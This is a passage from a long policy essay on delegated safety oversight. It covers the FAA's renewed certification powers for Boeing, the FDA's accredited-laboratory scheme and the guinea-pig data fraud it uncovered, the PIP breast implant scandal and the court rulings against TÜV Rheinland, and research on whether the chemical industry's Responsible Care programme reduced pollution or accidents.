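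The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX aircraft from Boeing's unit in 2019 and certified this one itself, so delegation does not explain why the final check missed the fault. An inspector who examines a finished aircraft is unlikely to find bolts missing behind a cabin wall unless a record shows that someone removed them.

After the accident the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. The limit put far more revenue at risk than the FAA's earlier fines. However, investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept production well below the limit for much of 2024, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for alleged violations around the time of the accident.

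### The system becomes compulsory

The FAA issued its rule on safety management systems for manufacturers in April 2024, 15 years after Boeing argued that one wasn't needed. The rule covers companies that hold approval for both an aircraft's design and its production, as well as charter airlines and air tour operators. It took effect on May 28, 2024, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations*, and organisations have one to three years to comply, depending on their type. The last deadline is in 2027.

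The FAA had already accepted Boeing's safety management system, so the rule's main effect on the company is that the FAA can now enforce the system without a settlement. The rule may not make the system work better. The expert panel doubted that the FAA had the staff and skills to oversee such systems at manufacturers, and urged the agency to agree with the industry on clear measures of success.

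The rule's requirement for a code of ethics could easily become a formality. The FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes* describes a code that "clarifies that safety is the organization's highest priority". Boeing's policy described safety as its "top priority" until August 2023, when the company changed the wording to "safety is our foundation". Boeing can quickly restore the old phrase, so inspectors will learn more from whether managers can delay a delivery over a missing record without harming their careers.

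### Boeing regains its powers

The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years in May 2025. That September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power it had withdrawn for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. The FAA (2025) arranged for its own inspectors and Boeing's unit to issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

This produced a rare direct comparison between a company's inspectors and the government's. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that the two had made comparable findings about production quality, and it returned the power for all MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026. The result is encouraging, though Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. The comparison also could not reveal faults that both sets of inspectors would overlook, such as the missing bolts. The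 FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time earlier in production, where they would have had a better chance of catching that mistake.

The production limit has also risen, to 47 a month, after the FAA approved an increase in May 2026. Stephanie Pope, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, said the company uses its safety management system to decide when it is ready to increase production (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Boeing is aiming for 52 a month in 2027. If Boeing held production below the permitted rate because of a risk assessment, that would be good evidence that the system has real influence, since doing so would lose Boeing money.

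The FAA has kept some of the most important design work for itself. It approved the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The agency said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilot alerts (FAA, 2026). In October it certified the larger MAX 10, which triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line.

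### Could the FAA do the work itself?

Defenders of delegation point out that flying became much safer while manufacturers' engineers were doing this work. The Deepwater Horizon commission noted that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though the number of flights grew at least tenfold. It also argued that governments struggle to hire the scarce experts such work needs.

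Aviation safety improved greatly under delegation, but this does not show that delegation caused the improvement, because engines, navigation and pilot training also advanced over the same decades. Much of the safety record also predates 2009, when Boeing gained authority to run its own certification unit. It is therefore weaker evidence for the newer arrangement, which gives the company more control over its testers.

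The argument about staffing is stronger. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that replacing delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA had an interest in defending delegation, but even if the estimate was right, the cost was not prohibitive, at about $2 for each passenger US airlines carried that year. Finding the people would be much harder. The expert panel heard that both Boeing and the FAA were losing experienced certification staff and struggling to replace them, so the government would largely be hiring engineers away from companies that also need them.

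The FAA can keep responsibility for the few systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft, as it did with the MAX 7's flight controls, and delegate routine work to Boeing. This depends on knowing which systems those are. The engineers who needed to make that judgement about MCAS were working from an outdated description.

The FAA could also do more to protect the delegated staff it relies on. The panel suggested excluding managers outside the certification unit from the annual audits of its engineers, and making investigations of retaliation more independent. Neither measure would require thousands of new inspectors. The FAA's own managers would also have to support the delegated staff. Interviewees told the panel that FAA managers had sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegated staff, without consulting either.

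## Voluntary standards and approved laboratories for US medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most new medical devices that pose a significant risk can go on sale in the United States, but it seldom tests them itself. Makers supply the evidence, and many pay outside laboratories to produce it. Like Boeing's certification unit, these laboratories produce findings that a regulator relies on but are paid by the company that wants approval. They cannot approve a device themselves, as Europe's notified bodies can.

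Most devices that need FDA review take a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Much of the evidence comes from routine tests, such as those that check whether a device could give someone an electric shock or whether its materials irritate the skin.

### From standard to sale

For routine tests, the FDA relies on consensus standards. Committees of industry, government and other experts write these standards, which are voluntary unless a law adopts them. Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to recognise them. A maker can then file a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that its device meets the standard, and leave out much of the underlying data. Falsifying a declaration is illegal. A maker can also persuade the FDA's reviewers without using the standard, but this usually takes more work.

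An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The main standard for its electrical safety is IEC 60601-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Among other things, the standard limits the current that can leak from the device into the patient. For parts designed to connect directly to the heart, the limit is 10 microamperes in normal use and 50 when a single protection has failed.

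The maker hires a laboratory and agrees a test plan with it. Technicians measure the pump's leakage current during normal operation, then create a fault, for example by disconnecting the earth wire, and measure again. The laboratory gives its results to the maker, as the FDA's *Testing Laboratories* explains. The maker can then fix a defect before applying to the FDA, but the FDA may never learn of a failed test.

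If the laboratory belongs to the FDA's Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), the maker sends the FDA its declaration, a summary of the test results and a covering letter. The FDA then does not intend to ask further questions about how the laboratory did the tests. Its reviewers still decide whether the pump as a whole is equivalent to an older one.

Each laboratory's accreditation covers only certain standards. The FDA's *ASCA-Accredited Testing Laboratories* shows that one laboratory in Shanghai may test to IEC 60601-1 and to standards for incubators, pulse oximeters and surgical robots, but it lists no standard specific to infusion pumps for that laboratory. A maker of infusion pumps could use the laboratory for the general electrical tests but would need other evidence for the rest.

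Other hazards matter more than leakage. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, and makers carried out 87 recalls. Many of the faults lay in software or confusing controls. On some pumps a single key press could register twice, so a nurse who entered 10 got 100, and a pump with this fault could still pass every leakage test.

### Who accredits the laboratories

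Under ASCA, the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence, and the FDA's own requirements. A laboratory that passes then applies to the FDA for ASCA accreditation. The scheme began as a pilot and covers electrical safety and biocompatibility (whether a device's materials harm living tissue).

Device makers have been slow to use ASCA testing. Only five applications included it in 2022, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Releases ASCA Annual Report for 2022*. The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* reports 82 in 2024 and 136 in 2025. Of the 2025 applications, 123 were 510(k)s, a route that handles roughly 3,000 applications a year. The FDA found deficiencies in seven applications but asked for a complete test report in only one case.

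At the end of 2025 the scheme had 102 laboratories. Ninety-eight tested electrical safety and only four tested biocompatibility, the field where the FDA has found the worst misconduct.

### The guinea pigs that weighed the same

In February 2024 the FDA warned the industry that more and more outside laboratories were inventing test results or copying them from other applications. Numerous laboratories in China and India were involved, according to the FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), but the FDA named none of them. It told device makers to look for results that were "improbable or impossible on their face", but acknowledged that they might struggle to recognise data copied from someone else's application. Lenz and Mullen (2024), in *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?*, complained that the FDA had not described the alleged fraud in enough detail to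 help companies identify bad laboratories.

The FDA inspected two Chinese laboratories within weeks, MedTech Dive reported. It has since named three whose data it will not accept.

| Laboratory | FDA warning letter | FDA rejects all its study data |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Link, Tianjin | September 2024 | February 2025 |
| SDWH, Suzhou | September 2024 | May 2025 |
| CCIC Huatongwei, Suzhou | June 2025 | June 2026 |

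The FDA (2025) compared Mid-Link's reports and found that different groups of guinea pigs, tested on different dates, had identical sets of starting weights. The laboratory exposes the animals to an extract of a material and watches their skin for allergic reactions. Tests for toxicity to cells also gave the same or nearly the same results on different dates. In a pig study of a product that reinforces surgical staples, the bleeding scores and weight gains were implausible. Mid-Link promised an investigation with outside verification and asked for a meeting. The FDA refused to meet because the company had answered none of its five questions.

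Inspectors found that a study director at SDWH could not match raw data to the samples they came from, according to the FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024). The FDA later found improbable guinea pig weights there.

When FDA inspectors visited CCIC Huatongwei in January 2025, they found that nine guinea pig studies under four different directors shared six pages of photocopied records, including signatures. Staff wrote final reports from templates that already contained results and conclusions. The FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025) also describes cages without water bottles, and reports that the veterinarian said the animals got their water from cabbage. The FDA had announced its visit on December 27, and someone had modified every study folder on the archivist's hard drive around January 5, the day before the inspectors arrived.

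The laboratory blamed some identical tissue results on a pathologist who had resigned. It said no illness was recorded because technicians wrote "normal" whenever they judged a symptom unrelated to the device. The FDA (2026) rejected both explanations, noting that the study director had also signed the pathology records. Seventeen months after the inspection, the FDA decided to reject everything the laboratory produced. It published that decision on June 25, 2026, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026). The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists all three laboratories as barred until they fix the problems. The FDA also warned a laboratory in India in late 2025 about "systemic failures" in oversight, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026).

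Rejecting all of a laboratory's data is a heavy penalty, because companies that want to sell in the United States have little use for a laboratory that cannot support an FDA application. The penalty also falls on the laboratory's customers. Alston & Bird's *Addressing Data Integrity Challenges in Medical Device Submissions* (2025) points out that the Mid-Link decision affected every applicant relying on Mid-Link's data, whether or not the applicant had done anything wrong. Device makers therefore have a strong reason to choose laboratories carefully, but doing so depends on being able to tell which ones are honest.

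Patients may already have received devices that these laboratories tested. In September 2024 the FDA said that some affected devices might be on the market and that it was reviewing past applications. It did not say how many devices were affected.

### Would accreditation have caught it?

ASCA accreditation might have exposed CCIC Huatongwei's violations. The scheme requires biocompatibility laboratories to follow the FDA's good laboratory practice rules, which CCIC Huatongwei broke, and an assessor who asked for several studies at once could have noticed the photocopies. None of the three laboratories appears in the FDA's *Withdrawn ASCA Testing Laboratories*, so there is no sign that any of them lost accreditation. Only four biocompatibility laboratories were in the scheme, so most device makers were buying their tests elsewhere.

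However, accreditation is poorly suited to catching copied results. It establishes that a laboratory can do a test properly, but a competent laboratory can still save money by skipping the test and reusing old results. An assessor also sees only one laboratory's records, and usually just a sample of them, whereas the FDA holds applications from thousands of companies and could compare the reports in them.

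ASCA could make that comparison harder. Its main benefit to manufacturers is that they can send a summary instead of a complete report. A summary is less likely to include the weight of each guinea pig, the kind of detail that exposed Mid-Link. The FDA can still ask for the full report, but it rarely does.

The scheme's record is also mixed. Since January 2024 the FDA has removed four accredited electrical-safety laboratories, all in China, including two branches of the Swiss testing company SGS. It had concerns about the integrity of data from some of them but does not say which. All four had previously satisfied an accreditation body and then the FDA. In September 2025 the FDA said its audits had uncovered the failings.

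By the end of 2025 the FDA had audited four ASCA laboratories. Two lost their accreditation and the other two cases were still open. The audits show that laboratories need continued checking after they are accredited, but not that half of the 102 would fail, because the FDA may have picked laboratories it already suspected. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC Withdraws Accreditation from Chinese Labs* describes similar trouble at another US agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, where four laboratories lost their status for reasons that included falsified reports and concealing that international authorities had already withdrawn their accreditation.

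The FDA recommends ASCA laboratories but tells makers that using one does not replace assessing the data independently. Under a separate programme, it also lets outside organisations review some device applications. In September 2026, GAO's *Medical Devices* called for stronger policies on auditing those organisations.

### Pre-Cert: judging the company

Product-by-product testing also works poorly for software, which changes faster than reviewers can read applications. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert to test whether it could assess a software maker once and then review its products more lightly. It chose nine companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

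The FDA planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". A company could use its own measures to show that it did well in these areas, since a start-up and a conglomerate work differently. The FDA would then sort each product by how serious the patient's condition was and how much a doctor would rely on the software. A precertified company could release low-risk products without review and get a shorter review for riskier ones. In return, it would monitor how its software performed in use and share the results.

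This resembled the FAA's trust in Boeing's organisation, and it raised the same problem of how to tell whether staff follow a company's written processes. In October 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith also questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority to run such a scheme.

The law proved to be the obstacle. It requires the FDA to judge devices, and evidence that a company is well managed cannot legally replace evidence about a particular product. The FDA tried to work within its existing powers by using De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, but nine companies put forward few suitable products. De Novo also creates a category that competitors' similar products can later enter through a 510(k), so the FDA could not reserve the lighter treatment for companies it had appraised. It also had no general power to demand the continuous performance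 data the scheme depended on.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that an approach of this kind would need new legislation. Because the FDA had tested the method alongside ordinary reviews, the pilot did not establish whether companies with good appraisals release safer software. To its credit, the FDA did not give the volunteers a faster route to market based on an unproven test.

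### The Voluntary Improvement Program

The FDA has had an easier time with factories, because there it offers to adjust its own oversight without having to replace a legal test. The Voluntary Improvement Program grew out of a pilot that started in 2018. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership between industry and government, runs it with ISACA, a professional association that owns the program's appraisal method. The method derives from a model that Carnegie Mellon University developed to assess software contractors for the US military.

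Appraisers interview the people who do the work and rate how mature the factory's practices are, from improvised to measured and steadily improving. They do not audit legal compliance, and nobody passes or fails. The factory gets the detailed findings, while the FDA receives much less. As at INPO, this privacy is meant to encourage staff to talk openly about problems. In return for participation, the FDA may consider it when planning routine inspections and may handle some manufacturing changes faster. Sites with serious compliance problems are not eligible.

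The consortium and ISACA have reported fewer defects, quicker improvements and savings at participating factories. Most of these results come from the companies, and the organisations that publish them run the programme or supply its appraisals. The results may be accurate, but factories that volunteer are probably better managed to begin with, and those with disappointing results have little reason to publicise them. Comparing recalls and complaints at appraised factories with those at similar factories that never joined would provide much stronger evidence.

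Excluding troubled sites makes sense for a programme that offers lighter inspection. It also means that the programme, unlike INPO, gives the least help to the sites that most need to improve.

### Cybersecurity becomes law

For several years, the FDA addressed the cybersecurity of medical devices through recommendations. It published guidance on designing secure devices in 2014 and on fixing weaknesses after sale in 2016. Manufacturers could depart from this guidance if they met the general legal requirements for safety and quality some other way.

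In a 2017 survey that the Ponemon Institute carried out for the software company Synopsys, only about half of device makers said they followed the FDA's guidance, and 17% said they were taking significant steps to prevent attacks. Synopsys sells security tools, so it had an interest in results that showed weak security, but the device makers were describing their own practices and were unlikely to exaggerate their negligence.

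In 2014 an outside assessor warned St. Jude Medical, a maker of pacemakers and defibrillators, about security weaknesses in its equipment. Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017, and that April the FDA reprimanded Abbott for not properly including the assessor's findings in its own risk assessments. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance was optional, but the agency could act because its rules on quality systems were binding. In August 2017 Abbott offered a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

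Hospital equipment was no better protected five years later. In 2022 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, scanned more than 200,000 infusion pumps on hospital networks and found that 75% had known security gaps. Makers were not responsible for all of these gaps, because hospitals often fail to install available updates.

Congress made key parts of the guidance compulsory in December 2022. Makers of new internet-capable devices must now give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, provide updates and list the device's software components. Hospitals can use the list to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects their equipment. The requirements covered applications submitted from March 29, 2023, and from that October the FDA could refuse to begin reviewing an application that lacked the required information.

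This certainly changed what companies file. Its effect on the security of devices in use is harder to judge. Repeating the infusion pump scan would be the natural test, but hospitals often keep pumps for ten years or more, so most of those scanned would still predate the law. The law does not cover a device already on sale unless its maker applies to the FDA for a new version or a significant change.

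## The French breast implants that kept their European certificate

In the United States, fabricated laboratory results still have to get past the FDA. In Europe, most medical devices can be sold without a government agency's approval, but makers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, which they choose and pay. From 1997 to 2010, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For more than seven of those years, PIP filled implants with a silicone gel it had no permission to use.

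### What the certificate covered

European law sets broad safety requirements for medical devices, and voluntary consensus standards supply the details. A company's quality system is the set of written procedures by which it designs, makes and checks its products. If that system meets the relevant standards, a notified body must presume that it complies with the law, so most makers follow the standards.

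*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the procedure that applied to PIP under a 1993 directive. The notified body audited the company's quality system, which included a factory visit. For devices in Class III, the riskiest class, it also examined a design dossier. If satisfied, it issued certificates that allowed the company to put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU. It then had to inspect the company periodically. The directive allowed but did not require it to make unannounced visits and run tests.

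TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, so PIP had to submit its design as well. It submitted the design on February 25, 2004, and received its certificate 19 days later.

### The missing gel

The design specified a gel from an American supplier, NuSil, but by then PIP had been using a different gel for over a year. The criminal investigation dated the switch to October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Medical Xpress' *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017) reported that the substitute contained industrial-grade silicone and cost about a seventh as much as medical-grade silicone.

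TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the unapproved gel. The staff also deleted records of the gel's purchase from the company's database. In the cable-car example, Cedar deceived its tester in much the same way, by steering him to a good stretch of rope.

But PIP did not alter its records of the approved gel. They showed that its purchases from NuSil collapsed from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain NuSil's gel, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors were at the factory from November 24 to 26, 2004. They could have found the fraud without opening an implant, by comparing the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made.

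TÜV told the French courts that this comparison was harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how much the relevant implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That description is fair. But although old stock could explain one year of low purchases, it is a poor explanation for two years of falling purchases followed by none, while production was rising. The court also noted that asking NuSil one question about its deliveries would have settled the matter.

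### How the fraud came out

According to *Comparison of the Explantation Rate*, a clinical study of three brands of implant, an abnormal rise in ruptures of PIP's implants led to more frequent factory inspections. On March 16 and 17, 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency found that PIP had made many implants with a gel other than NuSil's. PIP went into liquidation on March 30, and TÜV Rheinland suspended the company's certificates.

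The agency found in two days what TÜV had missed for years, though the agency had the rupture figures to guide it. TÜV argued in court that PIP's ruptures had stayed in line with other makers' from 2002 to 2007 and rose only at the end of 2009. If so, the figures gave little early warning. Implants can take years to fail, and surgeons put in thousands more in the meantime.

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, PIP sold nearly a million implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, and there were an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than half of them had them removed after the French government recommended it as a precaution. By 2015 the health authorities had counted 7,500 cases of malfunction, leaking gel, infection or inflammation, some of which would have happened with sound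 implants too.

PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence and a €75,000 fine for fraud. He died in 2019.

### The EU Court's answer

PIP was insolvent, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, had them removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000. The lower German courts rejected her claim. They held that a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody had reason to suspect the manufacturer.

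Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of notified bodies. In February 2017 the EU court answered that they had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records. But they did have a duty to be alert, and when there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take "all the steps necessary" to decide whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that a notified body's work was meant to protect the people who end up with the device. It left the question of whether those people could claim damages to national law.

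Under this rule, a notified body must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but that evidence is most likely to be in records and products it has no general duty to examine. A notified body may therefore limit its duty to patients by examining less.

### Germany and France disagree

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, according to DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017). In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that more than 240 German decisions have gone in its favour and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also dismissed claims.

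French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In January 2017 the Toulon court, in a separate case, ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to 20,000 women as a first instalment. The Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 ruling in 2018. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), TÜV's French subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw material records, and the judges reasoned that the certifiers should have investigated further after doing so.

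The two countries reached different results mainly because their courts took different views of what TÜV's auditors had seen. The German courts proceeded on the basis that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records, and so had seen nothing suspicious. In France, TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The French judges concluded that the auditors had the evidence in front of them in 2004, and that the duty to investigate set out by the EU Court applied from then on.

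In February 2021 the Aix appeal court upheld TÜV's liability to 13,456 women. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not prove that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable that May, but only for a fixed period starting in September 2006, which excluded several hundred claimants (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

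The Cour de cassation confirmed on May 25, 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance". It struck out the Paris court's time limit. It also found a contradiction in the Aix judgment, which had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. It left the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon. The Cour de cassation ruled on the certifier's liability again in January and June 2024, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026) in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*. In their summary, a certifier can be liable if the circumstances called for inspections that could have revealed the defect.

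Final awards have been larger than the first instalments. The Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each in early 2023, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). A year later, Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant* (2024) reported an order to pay over €10 million to 605 women, most of them from Great Britain. That also comes to roughly €16,500 each.

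### TÜV's defence

TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it along with everyone else. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes a sophisticated fraud in which PIP gave auditors extensive false paperwork and systematically concealed the other raw materials it used. The company says the rules required it to check how PIP worked, and that testing finished implants was not part of its job. France's criminal courts have definitively recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, as Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reported.

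The French civil courts found that TÜV had been careless, even though PIP had lied to it. The directive did not require product tests, but that does not fully excuse TÜV. Buying the specified gel was one of the procedures TÜV was there to verify, and the purchasing records showed that PIP had stopped following that procedure.

A woman choosing an implant with a CE mark could reasonably assume that somebody independent had checked what was inside, but TÜV had approved only a description of the implant and the procedures for making it. The 1993 directive let it do so without testing the implants themselves, and a notified body that regularly tested its clients' products would have cost more than its competitors.

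### Surprise visits and fewer notified bodies

The European Commission began tightening the system before the court cases had ended. In 2013 it recommended that notified bodies visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years and check a sample of recent products. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other countries inspect a notified body alongside its national authority. Until then each country had designated and supervised its own notified bodies, so a weak certificate issued under one lenient government was valid across the whole European market. Some notified bodies lost their designation or gave it up, and the number covering medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60.

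In its 2017 ruling, the EU Court said that the old directive did not generally require unannounced visits. This briefly caused uncertainty, which Informa Pharma Intelligence described in *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*. The EU removed the doubt with a new regulation, which it adopted that spring and has applied since May 2021. Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, presented the regulation as a consequence of the implant scandal.

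The regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples during them. For Class III devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a company has bought or made matches the number of finished devices, which nobody checked at PIP.

Unannounced auditors would probably have found PIP's gel, because the French courts found that its staff hid it only when they learned that an audit was coming. The fraud lasted almost seven and a half years. Unannounced audits at least every three years would have guaranteed at least two visits in that time, but the regulation's minimum would have guaranteed only one, which could have come as late as 2007.

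The materials check may be the better protection, because it works even if the company knows the auditors are coming. To pass it, PIP would have had to forge NuSil's invoices, which a call to the supplier would have exposed, or buy the expensive gel without using it, which would have eliminated the savings from the fraud.

Under the regulation, manufacturers still choose their notified body and pay its fees. Indian factories had a similar arrangement with their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues found that those auditors skewed results in the factories' favor.

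### The queue for certificates

Every notified body had to apply for a new designation under the 2017 regulation and pass a joint assessment. Many took a long time to pass, and some did not apply. According to the French health products agency ANSM, France had only one designated body, GMED, until Afnor Certification became the second in April 2024. French manufacturers could use notified bodies in other EU countries, but manufacturers from elsewhere could use those bodies too.

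The regulation also required new certificates for devices already on sale. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals and manufacturers warned that useful devices would disappear from the market because there wasn't time to assess them. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. Many devices therefore stayed on sale with certificates issued under the old directives.

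The shortage may have made notified bodies a little more independent, because a manufacturer can hardly threaten to take its business elsewhere if it would have to join another queue. But a long queue leaves a notified body less time for each client, and surprise visits take experienced auditors away from applications that are already late.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Among other changes, the proposal would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews in proportion to a device's risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before it can become law. Renewal on a fixed date is probably the safest requirement to give up, since TÜV Rheinland renewed PIP's approval in 2004 and 2007, and issued a second design certificate in May 2009, while PIP was using the wrong gel.

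## Measured tests of pledges and auditors in other industries

In the PIP fraud, a certifier missed a deception for years, but we cannot learn from one case how often this happens or whether paying certifiers differently would help. Nor can we compare INPO's members with non-members, because there are none. Better comparisons are possible in other industries. Only some American chemical companies joined Responsible Care, so members can be compared with non-members, and in Gujarat, India, economists randomly assigned auditors to factories.

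### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The scheme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

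King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

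Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Members also improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members, on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies changed status. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by almost half over the ten years, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even if the scheme had caused none of them.

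This study is weakened by the fact that companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut were the most eager to join, they would have improved slowly anyway. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect the pollution being measured. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less to lose by joining Responsible Care, but that pressure gives it no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change, Responsible Care is the likelier cause.

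In a sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The method fails if companies pass cleaner techniques from one plant to another, but such sharing would tend to make Responsible Care look better than it was. The size of the effect is less certain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by the same team, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7 to 9% in pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. The two research teams agree that membership did not reduce pollution, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

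### Fewer accidents

The same economists found a much more favourable effect on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of these a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

The estimated 69% reduction is probably too high. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The 69% comes from a model in which members would have had 4.31 without the scheme, almost four times the non-members' rate. Members did tend to be larger companies in dirtier branches of the industry, but that may not fully explain so large a gap. The result also passed only a loose test of statistical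 significance, and the effect on fatal accidents did not pass even that. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, which would be a reduction of about 30%.

Even the smaller effect would be valuable, and the scheme could plausibly prevent accidents without cutting pollution. An explosion costs a company damages and insurance. Managers can lower the risk by being more careful, and workers have good reason to help. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict many of the chemicals on the reporting list. Responsible Care relied mainly on self-audits and pressure from other chief executives at regional meetings, which could persuade managers to do something already in their company's interest.

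The scheme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry began to regulate itself. Outsiders may have noticed a real improvement in safety, or membership in the scheme may have reassured them more than it should have.

### Outside certification

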